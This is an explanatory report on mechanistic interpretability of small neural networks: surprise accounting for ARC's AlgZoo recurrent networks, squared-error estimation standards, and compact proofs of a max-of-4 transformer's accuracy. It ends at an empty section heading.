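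A direct measurement is possible in principle. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network's weights, move away in random directions, and record how far they can go before the behaviour changes by more than a set amount. From those distances they estimate the volume of the surrounding region, and so the chance that random weights fall inside it. A plain average of the samples greatly underestimates the volume, because most of it lies along a few rare directions in which the weights can move a long way, so they sample such directions more often and correct for the oversampling. Applied to M(2,2), the method would still give only an upper bound on the number of bits, because equally accurate networks also exist outside this region, such as the copy with its neurons swapped.

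Volume also explains why a network with ten parameters can need so few bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) assigns a trained model a code whose length is the logarithm of a ratio, the total volume of parameter space divided by the volume in which the error stays within a tolerance. A model that works with loosely specified weights takes up more volume, so its code is shorter. In M(2,2), accuracy depends on five numbers (p, q, r, s and the ratio u/v), and the near-equalities impose two conditions on them. Halving the tolerated error therefore cuts the volume to about a quarter, which adds 2 bits (own calculation). If all ten weights had to be precise, halving the error would add 10 bits.

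### How precisely to check the near-equalities

ARC checked the yellow wedges to 11 bits because that is how closely the coefficients agree. A scorer could save bits by checking them less precisely, but would then predict more mistakes. To quantify the lost precision, this report's own calculations below switch to the wording "right on each of N inputs", with N = 13,000 random inputs.

With no explanation, each input is a coin toss and the total is 13,000 bits. Checking the ten signs adds ten bits of explanation and shows that the network is right on every pair in which one number is positive and the other negative. For positive x₀ and negative x₁, for instance, only neuron B is active, so Δ is positive and the network correctly picks the second position. Half of all random pairs have opposite signs. If the observer treats the other half as coin tosses, the chance of a right answer on a random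 pair is 3/4. The surprise is then 0.415 bits per pair, or about 5,395 bits in total, which is over 7,600 fewer than with no explanation.

After the eight remaining checks of sizes and coefficients, the only choice left is how precisely to check the near-equalities. If we check each near-equality to t bits, the explanation takes 18 + 2t bits, and the largest mismatch it allows gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵗ/(2π).

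| t | Explanation cost | Mistakes predicted in 13,000 | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 28 | 64.7 | 93.5 | 121.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 45.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 38 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 40.9 |
| 11 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 41.5 |

Each extra bit of precision adds 2 bits to the explanation, one for each near-equality, and halves the remaining surprise. Going from 9 to 10 bits of precision is worthwhile because it removes 2.9 bits of surprise, but going from 10 to 11 is not, because it removes only 1.5.

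The best precision also has a formula. For a small error rate e, the surprise of a right answer, log₂(1/(1 − e)), is close to e/ln 2, so the total is

18 + 2t + N × 2⁻ᵗ / (2π ln 2).

Its slope with respect to t is 2 − N × 2⁻ᵗ/(2π), which is zero when

2ᵗ = N / (4π).

For 13,000 inputs this gives 2ᵗ ≈ 1,035, or t just over 10. The term N × 2⁻ᵗ/(2π) is the number of mistakes the explanation predicts. At the best precision this is exactly two, one for each near-equality. More precision would add more bits to the explanation than it would remove from the remaining uncertainty.

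The best precision depends on how many inputs the phenomenon covers. For 100 inputs, 3 bits per near-equality are enough, and the total is 26.9 bits. For 1,000 inputs, the best whole number of bits per near-equality is 6, and the total is 33.6 bits. Each doubling of the number of inputs adds one bit to the best precision and two bits to the total, while the total with no explanation doubles.

The trained network limits this because its coefficients agree only to about 11 bits. Above roughly 25,700 inputs, the formula requires a closer match than M(2,2) has. With that many inputs, the network should make at least two mistakes, so it is usually no longer right on every input. Even at 13,000 inputs, only about 36% of random batches contain no mistake, and the 1.5 bits in the last row of the table are the surprise of drawing such a batch.

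Statisticians know this trade-off from minimum description length, a method for choosing the model with the shortest combined message for the model and the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the simplest version, the two-part code, in which a sender transmits a model's parameters and then the data encoded using them. The sender must round the parameters, and the precision affects the total. Two-part codes are generally not the shortest available, so these facts about the network may allow a lower total than the 40.9 bits at the best precision.

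Minimum description length would look for the shortest rule that produces the right answers, and "pick the smaller number" is far shorter than any description of M(2,2). Surprise accounting instead takes the network as given and scores an explanation of why its weights follow that rule.

They also lead to different amounts of precision. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* cites a result of the statistician Jorma Rissanen, that a parameter fitted to n observations should be given about ½ log₂ n bits, because its standard error shrinks like 1/√n and finer digits would carry no information. For 13,000 observations that is 6.8 bits, against the 10 found here. The figures differ because small errors in a parameter do more harm in M(2,2) than in an ordinary statistical fit. In an ordinary fit the harm grows with the square of the error, while in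 M(2,2) the number of mistakes grows in direct proportion to the mismatch.

### Weights that are always right

The analysis also shows how to build a better network than the trained one. ARC gives these weights:

W_in = (+1, −1)

W_hid = (−1, +1) into neuron A and (+1, −1) into neuron B

W_out = (+1, −1) for the first position and (−1, +1) for the second

In the notation above, p, q, r and s are all 1, and u and v are both 2. The yellow wedges have closed completely, and the decision boundary is the diagonal.

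When the first number is positive, as in the pair (3, 5), neuron A holds 3 and B holds 0 after the first step. After the second step, A holds ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and B holds ReLU(−5 + 3) = 0. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

The input (−2, −7) has a negative first number, so neuron A holds 0 after the first step and B holds 2. After the second step, A holds ReLU(−7 + 2) = 0 and B holds ReLU(7 − 2) = 5. The logits are −5 and 5, so the network picks the second position, where the −7 is.

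The same steps with letters in place of numbers give A₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁) for either sign of x₀. The logit difference is then 2(x₀ − x₁), which has the right sign whenever x₀ and x₁ differ.

Other weights also work. Any p and s between 0 and 1 and any positive u and v will do, as long as r = 1 + (u/v)(1 − p) and q = 1 + (v/u)(1 − s). These two equations make the coefficients in the yellow wedges exactly equal (own calculation). For example, if p and s are 0.5 and u equals v, r and q must be 1.5. Training brought M(2,2) to within about 1 part in 2,048 of satisfying both equations.

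## What happens when the network has 32 or 432 parameters?

The 40-bit explanation of M(2,2) goes through the input plane one wedge at a time. Two larger networks from the same family are a test of how far that approach can go. M(4,3) has four neurons and 32 parameters, and it picks out the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy on random inputs. M(16,10) has sixteen neurons and 432 parameters, and it picks out the second-largest of ten with 95.3% accuracy.

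### How fast the regions multiply

Each wedge of M(2,2) is a region in which no neuron switches on or off, and a recurrent network gains such regions with every number it reads. After the first number there are two, one for each sign, because each neuron's weighted sum is a multiple of that number. If the earlier numbers stay fixed while the newest rises from far below zero to far above it, each neuron switches once. If d neurons switch at d different values, they divide that range into d + 1 intervals. For M(2,2) this gives 2 × 3 = 6 regions, the six wedges.

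For M(4,3), the second number brings the count to 2 × 5 = 10 regions, and the third splits each region into 5 to 11 pieces. The number of pieces can exceed 5 because the order in which the neurons switch may vary within a region, but four straight cuts divide a flat slice into at most 11. The total is therefore between 50 and 110 (own calculation).

With sixteen neurons, each new number multiplies the count of regions by at least 17. The table compares that minimum with the size of the weights, at 32 bits per weight (own calculation).

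| Numbers read | Regions, at least | Bits in the weights |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 34 | 9,728 |
| 3 | 578 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 9,826 | 10,752 |
| 5 | 167,042 | 11,264 |
| 10 | 237 billion | 13,824 |

Once the network has five inputs, checking every region takes more bits than the weights contain, even at one bit per region. Such an explanation exceeds the upper limit on the bits of optimisation, so it can't amount to full understanding. ARC adds that the growth in the number of regions also makes the method too slow to compete with random sampling.

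M(4,3) is less clear-cut. Its weights take up 1,024 bits, and one bit for each of 110 regions would fit easily within that limit. But the limit is loose. For M(2,2) it was 320 bits, while the rough estimate for the optimisation itself was 27 bits. ARC does not consider a region-by-region explanation of M(4,3) adequate.

### Symmetry in the 32-parameter network

ARC instead uses approximate symmetries in M(4,3), which reduce both the computation and the surprise of the explanation.

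The hand-built version of M(2,2) shows how a symmetry can do this. Its weights have p = s, q = r and u = v, so reversing the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping neurons A and B, which turns Δ into −Δ. Whatever is true of the three wedges with positive x₀ is therefore true of the other three, with signs reversed. In the trained M(2,2), this shortcut would add more bits than it removes, because it replaces one 11-bit near-equality with three equalities between weights that need about the same precision (own calculation). The shortcut becomes more useful as networks grow, because the number of equalities depends on the number of weights, while the symmetry covers half the regions however many there are. The task of M(4,3) suits this symmetry, since the middle of three numbers stays in the middle when all the signs reverse.

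When a symmetry is only approximate, the observer treats slightly different weights as equal. The differences add to the remaining surprise, which offsets some of the saving. ARC produced two estimates of M(4,3)'s accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. The researchers found they could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" have a full understanding of the network, but call this "less clear" than for M(2,2).

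The analysis also led to better weights, as it did for M(2,2). A hand-built network of this kind cuts the error rate from 1.5% to 0.01%.

### A running maximum in two neurons

For M(16,10), ARC looked for recognisable quantities in the hidden state. After rescaling the neurons, its researchers found a pair, numbers 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. If N₂ and N₄ are their current values and x is the number that the network reads next, the new values are approximately

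new N₂ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄)

new N₄ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄)

Together, neurons N₂ and N₄ track m, the largest number read so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). The claim is that N₂ + N₄ always equals m, and that N₂ equals m from one step earlier.

The proof is by induction. Both neurons start at 0, and so does m. Suppose the claim holds at some step, so that N₂ + N₄ = m. The new N₂ is ReLU(m), which is m because m is never negative. The new N₄ is ReLU(x − m). For any two numbers,

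ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b,

since both sides are a − b when a is larger and 0 when it is not. The new N₄ is therefore max(x, m) − m, which is the amount by which x raises the maximum. Adding the two gives max(x, m), the new maximum, so the claim holds at the next step as well.

With the inputs 0.3, −0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, the pair (N₂, N₄) takes the values (0, 0.3), (0.3, 0), (0.3, 0.9) and (1.2, 0). The sums are 0.3, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2, as they should be.

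### Leaving one number out

Three more neurons build on this pair. Their approximate rules, with the values from the previous step on the right, are

new N₆ = ReLU(N₂ − x)

new N₇ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x)

new N₁ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from the maximum of everything read so far, because N₂ + N₄ is the old maximum. Neuron 6 receives only N₂, which lags one step and does not yet include the previous number, so it subtracts the newest number from the maximum of everything read so far except the previous number.

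Neuron 1 takes one more line of algebra. Write m for the maximum before x arrives, y for the number read just before x, and L for the maximum that leaves out the number before y. Then N₆ is L − y and N₇ is m − y, so

N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ = m + (L − y) − (m − y) = L.

The result is max(L, x) − x, the maximum of everything except the number two places before the newest, minus the newest.

In the example, after the fourth number, neuron 7 equals 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2, so it equals 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the −0.5 and equals 0.4. Leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, and leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum. A full set of these "leave-one-out" maxima therefore contains the second-largest number, which the network has to locate.

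ARC extended the pattern by hand into a network with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. Some of its errors probably come from the 0 built into the running maximum. If the second-largest number is negative, leaving out the largest gives 0 instead of that number. ARC does not give this as the cause, but it happens in 11 of 1,024 random sequences, or 1.1% (own calculation), which is close to the error rate.

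### Why five neurons earn no score

The hand-built network shows one way to do the task, using 22 neurons. M(16,10) has only sixteen, so it can't be using the same scheme, and ARC has not matched most of its neurons to anything in that scheme. The five neurons above were easier to explain because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, while most of the other eleven have dense connections.

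ARC also left the approximation errors out of its analysis, and they grow as one neuron's output feeds into another. If the two weights into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, the stored maximum would shrink by 2% at every step without a larger number. A first number of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.28 by the time the tenth arrived, so a tenth number of 1.3 would wrongly count as a new maximum (own calculation, with made-up weights).

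The partial explanation adds up to roughly 274 bits of surprise so far (own calculation). The five neurons have 17 incoming weights each, and rescaling sets the size of one weight per neuron, which leaves 80 to compare with 0, 1 or −1. ARC does not publish how closely they agree, but a loose estimate of 3 bits each gives 240 bits. The signs of the 15 weights that are not near zero add 15 bits, and picking out the five neurons adds about 19. The explanation does not lower the remaining surprise at all, because nothing in it connects the five neurons to the network's answers. An observer who accepts it would still expect 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing among ten positions. Similarly, the pattern of AND and OR gates in Hilton's circuit did not lower the remaining surprise until the observer also knew the pattern of NOT gates.

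ARC calls the explanation incomplete because its researchers have not turned what they know into an adequate estimate of the accuracy. They expect that doing so would require shortening the region-by-region method using symmetries and then combining it with this kind of feature analysis. They also expect to need an algorithm for most of this.

### What readers of the post found

Two readers took up the problem in the comments on ARC's post. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and fitted what each receives from the hidden state with the formula

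a × (largest number so far) + b × (second-largest so far, or 0 if that is negative),

where a and b depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number arrived. The fit has an R² of 0.992, meaning that it accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though the figure is nearer 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

ARC's formulas already imply this form for three of the four neurons, and the fit adds the fourth, neuron 8. Neuron 6, for instance, receives the maximum of everything before the previous number. This is the largest number so far, unless the previous number was the largest, in which case it is the second-largest. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

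The other reader, Martin Keane, tried changing the inputs and removing neurons. Setting every input except the two largest to zero brought the network to 100% accuracy, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Removing almost any neuron hurt the accuracy badly, so the eleven unexplained neurons do contribute to it. Keane also found that the network appears to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. In both cases the hidden state spirals over the steps, and the output weights convert the angle along that spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates the two cases.

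Hilton replied by asking for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. An R² of 0.992 describes only the inputs that the reader ran, and ARC's ban on extrapolating from samples also applies to correlations between neurons. Keane partly met the request by pointing out that the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence after the network receives the largest number. If the sequence is known, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. Estimating the accuracy would also require deducing from the weights how likely each sequence is on random inputs.

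### Squared error against compute

The request was for an estimate, with no mention of bits, because ARC now mostly uses its other standard, which compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a network that is right with probability p, the accuracy measured on m random inputs has an expected squared error of

p(1 − p) / m.

For M(16,10), p(1 − p) is about 0.045. Running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 100 runs take about 290,000 and give the accuracy to within roughly 2.1 percentage points, while 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give it to within 0.21 points. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Guessing 10% takes no computation but has a squared error of 0.73, compared with an expected 0.045 for a single run (own calculation).

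ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always match sampling, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. For any network design, there should be a mechanistic estimator that works for every setting of the weights, as long as it is also given a suitable explanation of those weights that is no longer than a fixed multiple of their length. Given the time it takes to run the network m times, the estimator should have a squared error no larger than that of m random samples.

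As stated, the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the estimator to do well on average over a large family of questions about the same network, with too many answers for a short explanation to list. For M(16,10), ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the estimator's squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random starting points would be a better test but would take more compute.

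An example from ARC illustrates the intuition behind the conjecture and how the standard differs from surprise accounting. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary inputs, and a naive argument predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the gap. Perhaps only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains why the figure is 49% and not 50%. Surprise accounting would count any such coincidence found by the calculation against the explanation, while the squared-error standard counts only the computing time. This helps explain why ARC generally considers the squared-error standard easier to meet.

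This standard is still hard to meet for trained networks. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on M(16,10) or on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*. ARC has posed the M(16,10) case as an open challenge.

### Why ARC changed its emphasis

Before ARC adopted this goal in 2025, it had no benchmark for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. Researchers can prove or test by experiment whether a method beats sampling, but the bits of optimisation behind a trained network are hard to measure.

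The goal is also closer to ARC's intended use, which is estimating the chance of a failure too rare to appear in any sample. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

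ARC's current work starts with networks that have random weights, where there is no trained structure to find. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that passes its input through a series of layers without looping back. The method uses the weights and the known distribution of the inputs to calculate averages, variances and higher-order correlations one layer at a time, without running the network. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling.

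The methods break down as the number of layers grows. ARC also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step, so interesting structure can arise by chance. M(16,10) is both recurrent and trained. ARC acknowledges that estimation for trained networks is difficult "even for tiny models", and is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted with each step of training. An ARC researcher writes in a 2026 personal account of ARC's agenda that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding and using structure in a network.

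In June 2026 ARC announced a public contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve its methods for random MLPs. Entrants write a program that estimates a network's average outputs from its weights within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and the rules allow sampling. AIcrowd ranks the entries mainly by squared error, which it reduces by up to half for programs that use less than the full budget.

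The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cautions that the published methods are unrepresentative. It cites one entrant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to favour methods like ARC's. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

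The contest does not involve trained networks, so even a clear win over sampling would leave the M(16,10) challenge open. As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog had no further post on *AlgZoo*.

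## How does a max-of-k transformer work, and how short can a proof of its accuracy be?

Most of the neurons in M(16,10) have no known role. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers with many more weights but a much simpler mechanism, and uses that mechanism to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The proofs range from a full check of every input to short arguments that rely heavily on the mechanism, so a reader can see how much each piece of understanding shortens the proof and how much it loosens the bound.

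Each transformer reads four tokens, whole numbers from 0 to 63, and outputs the largest. It represents each token as a list of 32 numbers and has a single attention head, with no layer of ReLU neurons after it. It has 8,320 weights (own calculation). Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, or 2.3% of the 64⁴ = 16.8 million possible sequences. On average, a copy is right on 99.92% of all sequences and wrong on about 13,400.

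### Attend to large tokens and copy them

The transformer gives its answer at the last of the four positions. The logits there are the sum of the attention head's contribution and the contribution of the *direct path*, which connects the last token to the output without going through the head.

With so few possible tokens, each part of the network fits in a table. The QK circuit is a 64 × 64 table of attention scores between each possible last token and each token it might attend to. The OV circuit is another 64 × 64 table, where row t lists how much attending to token t adds to each of the 64 logits. The direct path is a third 64 × 64 table. Two smaller tables hold the effects of a token's position, which are slight. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

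In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the last token and rises steadily with the size of the token attended to. A *singular value decomposition* makes this precise by writing the table as a sum of simpler tables, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Each simpler table has a *singular value* that measures its size. The first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13, a ratio of roughly 620. The first simpler table's column is almost constant and its row increases with token size, so one row of 64 numbers describes nearly all of the attention.

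Each step up in token size adds 1.236 to the score on average. The head turns scores into proportions by exponentiating them, so a token gets e^1.236, or about 3.44, times as much attention as the token one below it.

The OV table does the copying. Its diagonal entry for token t, which raises the logit for answer t, is on average 21.7 logits above the other entries in its row, and it is the largest in the row for every token above about 6. The exceptions matter little, because only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain no token above 6 (own calculation).

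The largest token has the most competition when the other three tokens are all one below it. Its share of the attention is then 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) = 0.534. If every off-diagonal entry were exactly 21.7 below the diagonal, the right answer would be ahead of its neighbour by

21.7 × (0.534 − 0.466) ≈ 1.5 logits.

The maximum token gets 80% of the attention and a margin of 12.9 logits when the other three tokens are each 2 below it, and 93% and 18.7 logits when they are each 3 below it (own calculation).

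The last token alone could overturn a margin of 1.5 logits, because entries in the direct-path table have a typical size of 2.5. The OV entries also vary widely around their average. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest wrong answer in a row is usually at least 7 logits below the diagonal, and the gap between the highest and lowest entries in a row is typically about 43. If the two relevant entries were at the least favorable ends of those ranges, the wrong answer would be ahead by about 16 logits (own calculation). Only 252 sequences have one maximum and three copies of the next token down, far fewer than the 13,400 mistakes an average model makes. The averages therefore describe how the network works but not exactly where it fails, and a proof has to deal with the individual entries.

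### What counts as a compact proof

A *compact proof* in this work has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation, run on the weights of any transformer of this design, gives a lower bound on that transformer's accuracy. The second is a record of running the computation on one set of weights. The general argument is short and the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. The argument is about exact real numbers but the computation uses rounded ones, a gap they leave for later work.

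The length of a proof doesn't include the work of finding it. Some of the proofs below use a table of settings. Finding that table by the simplest method takes longer than checking every input, but the proof only has to contain the table and verify that it works.

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by *ablation*, which means replacing the parts of a network that the explanation leaves out, for example with zeros or averages, and checking whether the behaviour persists. A proof requires a harsher version, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. It gives the unexplained parts whatever values would reduce accuracy most, and the bound counts only the inputs that the network still gets right. Deleting the position effects, an ordinary ablation, left accuracy unchanged. The pessimal version assumes that position always favours the wrong answer as much as it can.

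### From 16.8 million sequences to pure sequences

The longest proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million sequences and uses no knowledge of the mechanism. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average.

The next proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, around 4 million times fewer, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It checks only *pure sequences*, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest one, the last one and one other.

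A short argument shows why this is enough, if we ignore position for the moment. Fix the largest token, the last token and one wrong answer. Let wₜ be the exponentiated attention score of token t, and let vₜ be the number of logits by which attending to t favours the wrong answer over the right one. Let c be what the direct path adds in the same direction. The wrong answer is ahead when

(Σ wₜvₜ) / (Σ wₜ) + c > 0, which is the same as Σ wₜ(vₜ + c) > 0,

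where the sums run over the four tokens in the sequence. In the second form every token contributes its own term, whatever the other tokens are. Replacing all the remaining tokens with the one that has the largest term can therefore only help the wrong answer. If the network is right even then, it is right on the original sequence.

In the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, the largest token is 50 and the last is 20. If the network is right on 10, 10, 50, 20 and on 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also be right on the original sequence, which is a mixture of the two.

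Token order complicates this because it slightly changes the attention each token gets. The cubic proof assumes the worst order, and also that position shifts the logits as if all the attention went to the worst position. This leaves about 179,000 cases to check, 94 times fewer than the number of sequences (own calculation). Most of the saving in computation, however, comes from treating the network as separate tables. The proof can compute each table once and look up the entries for every case, instead of running the whole network each time.

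This proof guarantees 4.6 percentage points less accuracy. The network is right on most of the sequences that make up this difference, but the proof doesn't rule out that position effects and the direct path combine to produce a wrong answer.

### Grouping the small tokens

A proof of less than cubic length can't check every combination of three tokens. Such proofs rely on attention dropping quickly as tokens get smaller. If every other token is at least some gap g below the maximum, the maximum gets so much of the attention that it hardly matters what the others are, and the proof can treat them all as one case.

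The figures above show roughly how large the gap has to be (own calculation). The largest token favours the right answer by at least 7 logits, with a weight of 3.44^g relative to a token g below it. Each of the other three tokens can favour a wrong answer by at most about 43. The right answer is safe if

3.44^g × 7 > 3 × 43,

which holds for g = 3 but not for g = 2. The direct path, which this calculation leaves out, can push the requirement higher. Gross and colleagues found gaps that were typically between 1 and 5.

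The proof counts any sequence that violates the gap as a mistake. If the same gap applied to every maximum, the share of sequences it kept would be

((65 − g) / 64)⁴.

Requiring a gap of 3 keeps 88% of sequences, and requiring a gap of 5 keeps 77% (own calculation). The sub-cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 0.702 and takes about 2²¹ operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof.

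The rest of its loss comes from choosing the worst case for different parts of the network separately. The direct path adds a term that depends on the last token and the wrong answer, and attending to the maximum adds one that depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. The quickest method takes the worst value of each term, but these may belong to different wrong answers, and the network can only give one answer.

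Suppose one part favours answer A by 10 and answer B by 0, and the other part favours A by −10 and B by 0. The sum is 0 for both answers, but the separate maxima add up to 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error with the mean+diff trick. The direct path depends much more on the answer than on the last token, so they average it over last tokens, add that average to the other part answer by answer, and take the worst case only for the small differences from the average. Without the trick, the sub-cubic bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349, although the proof is about as long and describes the same mechanism.

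Some even shorter proofs don't compute the full QK or direct-path tables. They keep only the largest simple tables from the singular value decomposition and bound the rest. The table below gives the average bound over all 151 models, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
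| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified QK table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Simplified QK table, rest bounded by singular values alone | 2²² | 0.284 | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified direct path, rest bounded by singular values alone | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified QK table and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
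| Simplified QK table, with no large products computed | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The bound of 0.0000034 corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. There are also 57 tokens above 6, so these are probably the sequences that repeat one of those tokens four times, leaving no other token for the network to pick (own calculation).

Simplifying the QK table doesn't shorten the proof when there are only 64 possible tokens, because the work of verifying the decomposition cancels the gain. The method scales better, though, so it should shorten proofs for networks with more possible tokens.

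None of the proofs simplifies the OV table. The table has 64 rows and columns, but it is computed through lists of only 32 numbers, so it can't be an exact copying table. Gross and colleagues found no explanation of how the weights copy 64 tokens through 32 numbers, so they had to compute the whole table and inspect its entries.

### How much each proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives the paper's measure of understanding, *unexplained dimensionality*. It counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the structure that the proof assumes is correct. The more of the mechanism a proof uses, the fewer numbers it must take from the network as unexplained facts.

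The first two values follow from the sizes of the tables (own calculation). A full check treats the network as an arbitrary function that produces 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, which is 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof uses three tables of 4,096 numbers and two of 256, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

The cubic proof therefore has more unexplained dimensions than the network has weights. The three large tables are products of smaller ones, so their entries can't all vary independently, but the proof doesn't use this fact. Unexplained dimensionality depends on how much structure a proof uses, which can be less than the network's design implies.

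Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that understanding makes proofs shorter. They also tend to have looser bounds, because a shorter proof compresses the network more and loses some accuracy unless the compression is perfect. Across all the proofs, better understanding therefore appears to go with looser bounds, but among proofs of the same kind, a better description of the network gives a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues explain this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

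They tested this on proofs that replace the QK table with its largest simple table. The replacement is more faithful when the ratio of the first singular value to the second is higher. For proofs that bound the rest with singular values, the fitted share of the true accuracy that the proof guarantees is

0.44 + 0.0002 × ratio.

A model with a ratio of 750 would get a bound about 5 percentage points higher than one with a ratio of 500, from a proof of the same length. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models, so other differences matter too.

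### Why small errors become large ones

After Gross and colleagues remove the largest simple tables from the QK circuit, what remains is a product of four matrices that looks like noise. The proof must bound how much this remainder could change the difference between two tokens' attention scores. For the model they examined most closely, the true maximum change is about 1.8, but finding it requires multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proofs avoid.

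The alternatives bound the product without computing all of it. One method uses the inequality

(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest difference between two entries in row k of B),

where a is a row of one matrix and B is the next matrix. The inequality is always true, but it lets every row of B choose its own worst pair of entries and assumes that all the signs line up. Applying it repeatedly, one matrix at a time, repeats that assumption at each stage.

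The last column of this table converts the bounds into steps of token size (own calculation). The network divides scores by √32 before exponentiating them, so one step of token size equals about 7 in these units.

| Method for bounding the remainder | Largest possible difference | Steps of token size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 | 0.8 |
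| Multiply their largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply their overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | about 400 |

With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that a token 14 below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum. Adding 14 to the gap of 3 worked out earlier gives a required gap of 17, which only 32% of sequences meet. This is close to 0.316, the average bound from proofs of this kind. The match is partly luck, since the same reasoning gives 88% for the sub-cubic proof, whose bound is only 0.702, but it shows how a harmless remainder can remove most of the guarantee. With the last method, the possible error exceeds the whole range of token sizes, so the proof would guarantee almost nothing.

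The gap between 1.8 and 97 comes from cancellation. A sum of 32 terms of size 1 with random signs is typically about √32, or 5.7, in size, while the worst case is 32. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, and in each round the worst case can exceed the typical size by a factor of up to 5.7. In this model the total factor is about 50 (own calculation).

Gross and colleagues also replaced the entries of the four matrices with random numbers drawn from similar distributions. The largest difference was then about 1.3, somewhat below the true 1.8. Assuming that the remainder has no structure therefore gives a roughly correct estimate of its effect. A proof would have to establish that assumption, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. This obstacle led ARC, which funded the work, to prefer heuristic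 explanations to proofs.

### Longer sequences and larger models

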